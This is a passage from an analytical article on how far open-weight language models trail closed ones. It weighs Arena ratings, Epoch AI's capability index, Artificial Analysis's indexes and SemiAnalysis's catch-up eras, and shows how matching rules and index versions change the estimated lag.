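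If private testing gave the leading closed model 11 points that its open-weight rival did not get, it would account for less than a quarter of the 49-point gap in March 2026, while a 50-point gain would account for all of it. The larger figure is hard to believe for that date, because in September 2025 Arena began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough people had voted on the released version. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), any developer may test several versions. Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models, so private testing may still give them a data advantage even if it no longer produces lucky scores.

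### What voters can and cannot judge

Arena users ask their own questions and vote for the answers they prefer. Their votes are useful evidence for a company choosing a general chat assistant, and developers cannot know the questions in advance as they can with a public benchmark.

Most of the votes concern short exchanges. About 70% are the first vote in their session, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, and Arena classifies only 5.5% of prompts as expert-level. A user can quickly see that an answer is clear and well organised, but may need hours to check a long proof or a large program. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well models do on long, consequential tasks.

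Votes may therefore understate the closed models' lead. In 2023, GPT-4's relative lead was largest on tests that required a model to act over several steps, which chat votes hardly measure. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival ranking based on votes, found that models that reason at length before answering did not consistently beat models that don't. Such reasoning helps a great deal in mathematics and programming, but apparently much less in everyday conversation.

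Votes can give models of different ages almost the same score. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena added in February, had 1,503, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model in Raschka's data for December, had 1,502. For longer work, Arena's Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, also ranks models by signs such as how often users have to correct them.

A lead in rating points does not correspond to a fixed number of months either. From March to November 2026, the highest closed rating rose by only 24 points, from 1,503 to 1,527. At that pace, a lead of 34 to 46 points would take 11 to 15 months to build up. At 80 points a year, the pace Epoch AI measured for the frontier up to mid-2025, it would take 5 to 7 months. The lag can also be counted from dates, but the date on which a closed model first reached a given rating can change whenever Arena recalculates old ratings.

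## Epoch AI's capability index

The three-month estimate of October 2025 and the four-month estimate of May 2026 are both based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks because, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a single one usually saturates within one to three years. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41.

### Putting different tests on one scale

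The idea comes from educational testing. If two students sit different exams, a teacher cannot compare their percentages directly, because one exam may be easier. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together from their results. It rates an exam as hard if even strong students do badly on it, and rates students as strong if they do well on hard exams. These estimates depend on each other, but the method works as long as enough students have sat more than one exam.

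Suppose that three invented AI models take two invented tests:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | no result |
| Q | 90% | 50% |
| R | no result | 75% |

Q took both tests. P did worse than Q on the easy test, and R did better than Q on the hard one, so R is more capable than P even though P and R never took the same test.

Working out by how much requires a formula that connects capability to scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use

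score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Well above that level, scores flatten out near 100%, and well below it they flatten out near 0%. The formula therefore allows for saturation.

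Rearranged, it gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / *α*.

If both invented tests have a slope of 0.1, Q's score of 90% on the easy test puts it ln(9) / 0.1 = 22 points above that test, and its 50% on the hard test puts it level with the hard test. P is level with the easy test, so it is 22 points below Q. R is ln(3) / 0.1 = 11 points above the hard test, which puts it 11 points above Q and 33 above P.

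With real data the slopes are also unknown, and no set of numbers fits every score exactly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these would have too few links to the others. The calculation uses no release dates, so any steady progress over time comes from the scores.

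The benchmark scores determine only relative positions. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling all the distances while halving the slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Expressing an ECI gap as a percentage would therefore be as arbitrary as doing so for Arena ratings.

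### What a point is worth

ECI values are hard to interpret without familiar examples. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5 mini an ECI of 142 at medium reasoning effort. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 139, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

The effect of one point depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

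| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

An 8-point gap centred on that difficulty corresponds to scores of roughly 30% and 70% on ARC-AGI, but 42% and 58% on WeirdML.

A gap in ECI points can be converted into time using the rate at which the best models improve. Ho and colleagues found that this rate was 0.55 units a year on their paper's own scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart in ECI, so the rate was about 13 ECI points a year. The top score has since risen at about the same rate, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.35 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that rate, an 8-point gap is equivalent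 to about seven months.

A gap in ECI points can also be translated into a difference in time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that capability correlates strongly with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). By their formula, a model that leads by 8 ECI points can handle tasks about three and a half times as long. They fitted the formula to models from 2025 and earlier, so it may not hold for later ones.

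### One number for many skills

The statistical model assumes that a single number can represent everything an AI model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and made the assumption for simplicity. The statistical model still predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

The errors are partly systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* responds to this kind of problem by estimating four abilities for each model instead of one.

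An open-weight model with the same ECI score as an earlier closed model may be well behind it on some tasks and ahead on others. If open-weight developers concentrate on the kinds of tests most common in the index, the estimated lag will be too short.

The scale is also least certain at the top, where the gap is measured. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. But older benchmarks can no longer separate the leading models. Many scores also come from outside sources that tested different models with different software and settings. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an article on the same work, describes the method as an early attempt and calls for better infrastructure to make scores comparable.

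### October 2025: 3.5 months

Epoch AI published its first ECI estimate of the gap on 30 October 2025. From January 2023 to October 2025, open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The headline rounds this down to "around 3 months". The average gap in ECI score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

The institute calculated these figures by plotting the highest ECI reached by each date, with one line for all models and one for open-weight models. The time lag is the average horizontal distance between the lines across the ECI levels that both cover. The score gap is the average vertical distance across dates.

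An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a closed model if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although its ECI was 125 and GPT-4's was 126.

Under this rule, the gap sometimes closed completely. Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September. In the October data, Llama scored 128 and Claude 130, a difference too small for the index to detect reliably.

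The estimate was least reliable for the most recent months. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 was the highest-scoring open-weight model, at 139.6, more than 10 points behind GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because newer models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 had too few results to receive an ECI score.

The warning was right, but because of a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In the data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B scores 145.8, which leaves a gap of only about 4 points in October 2025. In the same data, gpt-oss-120b scores slightly below the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax-M2 still has no score.

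### May 2026: four months

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, covered the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with a different procedure. For each of the 148 days, they:

1. found the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those released by that day,
2. compared it with the models that had led the index up to then,
3. found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the open-weight one,
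4. counted the days since that date.

The average of the daily results is the lag.

For the third step, Edwards and Emberson measured uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real ones, with some scores appearing several times and others not at all, and refitted the whole index each time. This shows how much each model's ECI depends on the particular results available. The open-weight model counted as having plausibly caught up with an earlier leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of these samples.

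They compared the two models within each sample because a different set of scores can shift the whole scale, so readers cannot apply the rule by checking whether the published intervals overlap. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the end of the period, has an interval of 148.4 to 159.3, which overlaps with GPT-5.5 Pro's interval of 155.8 to 167.5. Much of that overlap could come from uncertainty that affects both models in the same way.

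The average lag was four months, or six months under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model's own ECI estimate to be higher than the closed model's. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Edwards and Emberson compare this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Four months may be too short an estimate of the gap because of unreleased closed models. After the original publication, Epoch AI added that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which may also make the gap longer.

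### Kimi K2.6 as an example

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and its ECI is 151.60. The table lists every model that held first place on the index from GPT-5 onwards, according to Epoch AI's data. The last column shows how far behind Kimi K2.6 would have been on its release date if the model in that row were the latest leader it matched.

| Release date | Leading model | ECI | Last day in the lead | Lag of Kimi K2.6 in months |
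|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 6 October | 6.4 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 | 17 November | 5.1 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 10 December | 4.3 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 | 4 February | 2.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 | 18 February | 2.0 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 4 March | 1.5 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 | 22 April | 0 |
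| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | still leading on 28 May | – |

Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had overtaken GPT-5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro. Its score of 151.60 falls between two successive record scores for closed models. The closed frontier was last below that level on 17 November 2025, 154 days before Kimi K2.6, and first reached it on 18 November, 153 days before. The lag is therefore about five months measured from either date.

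The lag is longer when counted from the release of a model that Kimi K2.6 had overtaken, as in the looser method of matching one model to another. It is 6.4 months counting from GPT-5 Pro's release, or 8.4 months from GPT-5's.

Some strong closed models have no ECI score, including xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, from July 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on 1 August 2025. If Deep Think had scored at least 151.60, the strict lag would be 8.6 months instead of five.

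The 5% rule could shorten the lag. Kimi K2.6 is less than 2 points below Gemini 3 Pro, so it may well have beaten Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the samples, which would put the lag at 4.3 months. If Kimi K2.6 also beat GPT-5.2 Pro that often, the lag would be 2.5 months.

The score gap on 20 April was 6.1 points, measured against GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro raised it to 7.8.

### How much the matching rule matters

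The 5% rule favors open-weight models. A closed model that wins in 94 of 100 samples still counts as matched, although it is probably better. The rule also makes the estimated lag depend on the amount of data. With fewer benchmark results, the estimates would be less certain, open-weight models would count as matching more recent closed ones, and the estimated lag would shrink without any change in the models. The strict rule seems preferable for a best guess of the lag.

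But the strict rule gives too much weight to differences smaller than the index can measure. Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, has an ECI of 148.22, just above the 148.13 of OpenAI's o3-pro. Its lag on its release date was therefore 5.7 months, counted from when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro in first place. If its ECI had been 0.1 points lower, the lag would have been 7.6 months.

Averaging over many days makes such accidents less important, but it hides how much the lag moves. Under the strict rule, the scores in Epoch AI's table give these lags:

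| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Strict lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 |
| 26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.4 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | 5.7 |
| 19 April | Kimi K2.5 | 8.4 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | 5.1 |
| 28 May | Kimi K2.6 | 6.3 |

The lag fell by more than three months whenever Moonshot released a better model. The average over all 148 days is 7.0 months, a month more than the institute's figure for the strict rule. The average score gap in the same table is 8.2 points, close to the published 8, so the scores are probably not the main reason for the one-month difference. The institute may have treated near-ties differently.

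This comparison omits DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April, because it had too few results to receive an ECI. If V4 Pro was better than Kimi K2.6, the estimated lag for the last five weeks of the period is too long.

### Why three months and then four is weak evidence

Edwards and Emberson describe the 2026 gap as slightly larger than the earlier one. The two averages differ by only half a month before rounding, and four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The score gap rose from 7 points to 8, which is also well within its earlier interval.

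The estimates also cover very different periods. The October estimate covers almost three years, including the long wait for an open-weight model as good as GPT-4. The May estimate covers five months, in which only three open-weight models held first place.

The differences in procedure matter even more. In October the institute averaged over ECI levels, and in May over days. The October procedure also measured the lag from the date a closed model first reached a level, while the May procedure measured it from the last date on which the leader was not significantly better. For DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4, the October procedure gave a lag of about 14 months. In the May data, GPT-4 held first place until Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro appeared in February 2024. If DeepSeek-V2 still counts as a match for GPT-4, the May procedure would measure from that month at the earliest, giving a lag of less than three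 months.

This change makes lags shorter, so the actual increase could be larger than the one month suggested by the two headline figures. To check, the next table applies the same rule to the May 2026 scores for some of the open-weight models that set a new record for their group. The lag runs from the release of the first closed model with at least the same ECI to the release of the open-weight model.

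| Release date | Open-weight model | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3-70B | 122.7 | GPT-4 | 13.2 |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | o1-preview | 3.4 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.9 | o1 | 1.5 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 142.2 | o1 | 5.7 |
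| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | 145.8 | o3 | 3.3 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |

On this measure, the lag fell sharply in mid-2024, stayed mostly below four months for a year, and was between five and eight months for the last three models. Open-weight models may well have lost some ground after mid-2025, then, and by more than the headlines suggest. The evidence is thin because it rests on a handful of releases whose scores are uncertain by several points. The size of the change also depends on the starting point, since the gap in 2026 was less than half as long as in April 2024.

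A model's ECI score also depends on the edition of the index. In October 2025, Epoch AI gave each reasoning setting of a model its own score, while the May 2026 data have one score per model. Between the two editions, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 139.6 to 142.2 and o1 rose from 140.6 to 142.8, although neither model had changed. Comparisons of gaps over time should therefore use scores from a single edition.

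The index has changed again since May. Epoch AI now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each model directly instead of through repeated resampling. The new method estimates how noisy each benchmark is and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It also fixes GPT-5's score at exactly 150, whereas the May data gave GPT-5 an interval of 146.4 to 157.6. A new estimate of the general lag could therefore differ from four months even for the same models and dates. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of six to seven months comes from a separate index of hacking skills, so it does not show whether the general estimate would change.

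## Averages of many benchmarks: Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis

Artificial Analysis averages benchmark scores to produce its Intelligence Index, a simpler method than Epoch AI's, which estimates how hard each benchmark is before comparing models. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on the research institute Ai2's Olmo family of open models, calls the Intelligence Index the most popular benchmark for commenting on the gap. Several writers have calculated time lags from Artificial Analysis's data. SemiAnalysis also averages benchmarks, but uses different ones for each period.

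### How the Intelligence Index is built

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, from November 2026. The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%:

| Category | Test | What models do | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks from long office projects | 15% | yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows in simulated business software | 5% | yes |
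| | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | 5% | no |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to real software projects | 15% | yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | no |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 research tasks on the command line | 15% | no |
| | CritPt v2 | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% | yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 factual questions | 15% | yes |
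| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 difficult expert questions | 10% | no |

The firm runs all nine tests itself, under the same conditions for every model, so it does not rely on developers' own figures as some early comparisons did. It repeats five of the tests, three or five times each. Some totals are provisional, because the firm's page for a model can show an estimate while an independent evaluation is pending (Raschka, 2026).

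Computer programs check the results of some tests, such as Terminal-Bench, and AI models grade others. For AA-Briefcase, the models check each piece of work against a list of criteria and compare pairs of submissions. The firm turns the results into a chess-style rating *R*, which enters the index as (*R* − 500) / 2000. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the best model on this test in October, had a rating of 1,812, which counts as 66%.

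The AA-Briefcase judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Using judges from three companies makes it less likely that a judge's bias toward its own developer's models decides the result. But all the judges are closed models, so if they share a bias toward the way closed models write, the measured gap will be too large.

The score also depends on how long a model reasons before it answers. In the announcement of version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58 at its highest effort setting but scores 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 46. The published gap therefore reflects settings that many users would find too expensive.

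### The score gap during 2026

The gap in index points rose and fell several times in 2026:

| Date | Version | Best open-weight model | Its score | Best closed score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | GLM-4.7 | 42 | 51 | 9 |
| 30 April | 4.0 | Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| 17 June | 4.1 | GLM-5.2 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| July | 4.1 | Kimi K3 | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| 7 September | 4.2 | Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 6 |
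| 27 October | 5.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 58 | 12 |

The April scores are from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the June ones from yaroslavvb's data and the September ones from Goodtech's *L'IA ouverte talonne les géants propriétaires* (2026). The April article also gives scores from a year earlier, when DeepSeek V3 scored 22 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35, a gap of 13 points.

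Some of these changes came from new models. Between January and April, the best open-weight score rose by 12 points and the best closed score by 9, which narrowed the gap. Claude Fable 5.1 widened it again in September. Other changes came from new tests, since the table covers four versions of the index.

The July and October rows also include Kimi models whose weights Moonshot had not yet published. The best models that people could download on 27 October were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with 32 points each. They were 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights eight days later cut the gap with Opus 5.5 by more than half. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place from Opus 5.5 on 28 October, so the 12-point gap is a minimum for the period since then.

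### The same models on different tests

Artificial Analysis published nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, counting minor revisions. The firm replaces tests once the best models nearly master them, usually with harder ones. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on version 4.0 but 44 on version 4.1. Between the two versions, the firm replaced two tests, upgraded a third, dropped a fourth and gave more weight to tasks that take many steps.

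The best open-weight score falls from 54 in the April row to 51 in the June row because the index changed versions. On version 4.1, GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher than Kimi K2.6. The best closed score also fell, from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, according to the blogger datamager, even though models improved steadily over that year. The blogger found that one version change moved published scores by about 30% on average, and by up to 50% for one model.

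If a new version lowered every score equally, the gap would stay the same. In October it did not. Artificial Analysis reports that the gap was 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5. Four of the nine tests explain nearly all of the 12 points:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 |
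| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | at most 28% | 15% | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2 | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 |

(The firm gives 28% as the best open-weight result on FrontierCode, for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so Kimi cannot have scored more. The last column is the difference in scores multiplied by the weight.)

These four tests make up half of the index, and all were new or revised in version 5. On the other half, the two models score almost the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro even has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%.

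CritPt shows how choosing harder questions can widen a gap. Of the full test's 70 problems, Artificial Analysis left out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt, and it scores models on the other 40. If Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would both have solved all 30, their scores on the full test would be 78% and 69%. The gap would be 9 points instead of 16 because the same difference in the number of problems solved would be divided by 70 instead of 40.

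Both figures are correct. Problems that every leading model solves don't help distinguish between them, and on the remaining problems the gap is 16 points. But the increase in the gap from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5 cannot show that open-weight models fell behind in October.

A lag counted from the first closed model to reach a level is less sensitive to this, because it depends only on the order of the models, not on the spacing between their scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence that the order is more stable than the spacing. Zhu built a quality index from many benchmarks to study AI prices, then removed the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the spacing shifted enough to change the estimated yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices by 0.49 on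 a logarithmic scale, compared with a main estimate of 0.73. Still, a single change in the order can move a lag by months, as the ECI scores of Kimi K2.5 and o3-pro showed.

### From index points to months

yaroslavvb avoided mixing versions by using version 4.1 scores for every model back to 2023. Of 324 open-weight models in the data, 23 had set a new record for open-weight models, and yaroslavvb calculated the lag at release for each of these. It was longest for DeepSeek V3, at 9.8 months in December 2024, and shortest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 2.2 months in April 2026. The closed models that had first reached those levels were Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

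The 9.8-month estimate may well be too long. Under the same matching rule, Epoch AI's May 2026 data put DeepSeek V3 only 3.4 months behind o1-preview, the first model to reach its level. Version 4.1 uses tests meant for 2026 models, and models from 2023 and 2024 get so few answers right that chance can decide which ranks higher. yaroslavvb warns that the order is noisy for the oldest models, and removed one of them, Solar Mini, because the index ranked it above open-weight models that were clearly stronger at the time. Some of the apparent narrowing since 2024 could therefore come from the poor fit between old models and new tests.

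Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag and forecast that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. This forecast has the same difficulty, because the line's slope depends heavily on its earliest points, which are the least reliable.

Dborin's second result is that the average lag over 18 measures stayed just under five months. This and the first result can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because the lag in average scores can differ from the average of the lags on each measure. Suppose closed models gain 6 points a month on a coding test and 1 point a month on a knowledge test, and open-weight models are one month behind on coding and nine months behind on knowledge.

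- The average of the two lags is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 months.
- The score gaps are 6 and 9 points, or 7.5 on average. The averaged score of closed models rises by 3.5 points a month, so the lag on the averaged score is 7.5 / 3.5 = 2.1 months.

The tests on which closed models improve fastest affect an averaged score the most. Dborin found that the lag on the firm's coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lags on most other measures had grown moderately. If coding scores also rose fastest, the smaller coding lag is enough to reduce the lag on the overall index, even though open-weight models fell further behind on most of its parts.

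The forecast had not come true by its date. In late October Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind on the Intelligence Index, and on 3 December it was 93 days behind on the firm's other index. The flat line at just under five months was more accurate, although the 93-day gap was shorter, at about three months.

In a June 2026 talk recorded in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron gave a wider range of roughly three to nine months for how far open-weight models had trailed closed models since mid-2023. He compared Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out in November and December 2025.

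### The Progress Index and Raschka's lags

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. The firm describes it as a single consistent scale, estimated from its own tests with item response theory, the method Epoch AI's index also uses. Artificial Analysis now uses the Progress Index for its chart of open-weight and closed models, according to its *AI Trends*.

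Raschka chose the Progress Index for the same reason. The Intelligence Index is useful for comparing new releases, but its tests change between versions, and Raschka wanted to cover the period from May 2024 to December 2026 on one scale. These are the lags at release, counted from the first closed model to reach the same score:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release in days | In months |
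|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 | 2.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 | 5.7 |

These lags show no clear trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as far behind at its release as Llama 3.1 405B had been more than two years earlier.

For the two older models, the lags are longer than on Epoch AI's index, which puts Llama 3.1 405B 1.1 months behind and DeepSeek-R1 1.5 months behind under the same rule. The dates suggest that the two indexes match each of these models to a different closed model. GPT-4o came out 71 days before Llama, but on Epoch AI's index the first closed model at Llama's level was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released over a month after GPT-4o. Similarly, o1-preview came out 130 days before DeepSeek-R1, but Epoch AI's match is the full version of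 o1, released almost three months after o1-preview. The indexes differ only in whether they place each open-weight model slightly above or slightly below one closed model, and that is enough to double or triple the lag.

Ergo's 175-day lag shows how far behind the best American open-weight model was. It does not describe open-weight models as a group, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored 14 points higher than Ergo.

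Raschka's scores also show that a gap in points does not convert to months at a fixed rate. Closed models passed Ergo's score of 323 on 9 June and Kimi's 337 on 1 September, so 14 points correspond to 12 weeks. On 3 December the best closed model was 31 points above Kimi, a gain that took three months but would have taken about six at the summer's pace.

datamager had applied item response theory to the firm's results in August, before the Progress Index existed. On datamager's scale, open-weight models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5. Kimi K3 scored 1,846 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,900, the smallest gap in the whole series. datamager gives two recent rates of progress, 302 and 519 points a year, and at those rates 54 points are worth one to two months. That is shorter than Raschka's 95 days for the same model, partly because Raschka counts from the day a closed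 model reached Kimi's level and not from the size of the remaining gap.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

SemiAnalysis rejects the idea of one scale for all years and picks different tests for each of three eras:

- Early scaling, 2022 to 2024. The four tests cover school mathematics (GSM8K), short programs (HumanEval), trivia (TriviaQA) and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro).
- Reasoning, 2024 to 2025, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview. The tests include the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, which SemiAnalysis used despite its known faults because nothing else was as typical of the period.
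- Agentic, since 2025, when models began to carry out long tasks with software tools. The tests are Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, 𝜏³-Banking and DeepSWE, and cover programming, web research and customer service.

SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself and took the rest from Artificial Analysis and the DeepSWE leaderboard. To make the tests comparable, it expressed each result as a percentage of the best result on that test, then averaged the percentages with equal weights. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. The reasoning era started with a gap of 12.1 points between o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

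This way of normalising scores allows a new model to reverse the ranking of two older ones. Suppose model X scores 40 on one test and 60 on another, and model Y scores 60 and 45. If these are the only two models, Y leads by 87.5 to 83.3 after normalisation. If a third model then scores 100 on the first test and 60 on the second, X drops to 70 and Y to 67.5, which puts X ahead although neither model's test results have changed. A later release can therefore change which open-weight model counts as having caught up, and when.

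SemiAnalysis then measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. For the first era, it names Llama 3.1 405B as the model that closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo. That was in July 2024, almost 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. In the reasoning era, catching up took 8.5 months, until the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time to catch up halves with each era and calls the trend "remarkably consistent".

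### Does the time to catch up really halve?

Three eras give only two ratios, and both depend on which models mark the start and the end. SemiAnalysis admits that picking one leading model at a time is subjective. The table compares its choices with others that seem just as reasonable:

| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 |
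| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3-70B | 14 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 8.5 |
| | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 5.7 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

In the first row of each pair, the gap is 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months, so it roughly halves each time. In the second row, it is 14, 5.7 and 6 months, so it drops sharply and then stays about the same.

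The earlier end point is probably right for the first era. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 on SemiAnalysis's composite, 10 points more than it needed to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a weaker model may have matched it earlier. Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, had already matched the stronger GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. In November 2023, Chen and colleagues listed even smaller models that beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K and HumanEval, two of SemiAnalysis's four tests.

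The 8.5-month gap for the reasoning era is counted from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. If DeepSeek had to match the score of the full version of o1, released that December, the gap was 5.7 months.

For the agentic era, SemiAnalysis reports catch-up times from two starting points, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It prefers Opus 4.5, which most experts regard as the start of the era because it was reliable in use, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests. A study that measures catching up by test scores has a stronger case for starting from GPT-5.2, which shortens the time from 8.5 months to six.

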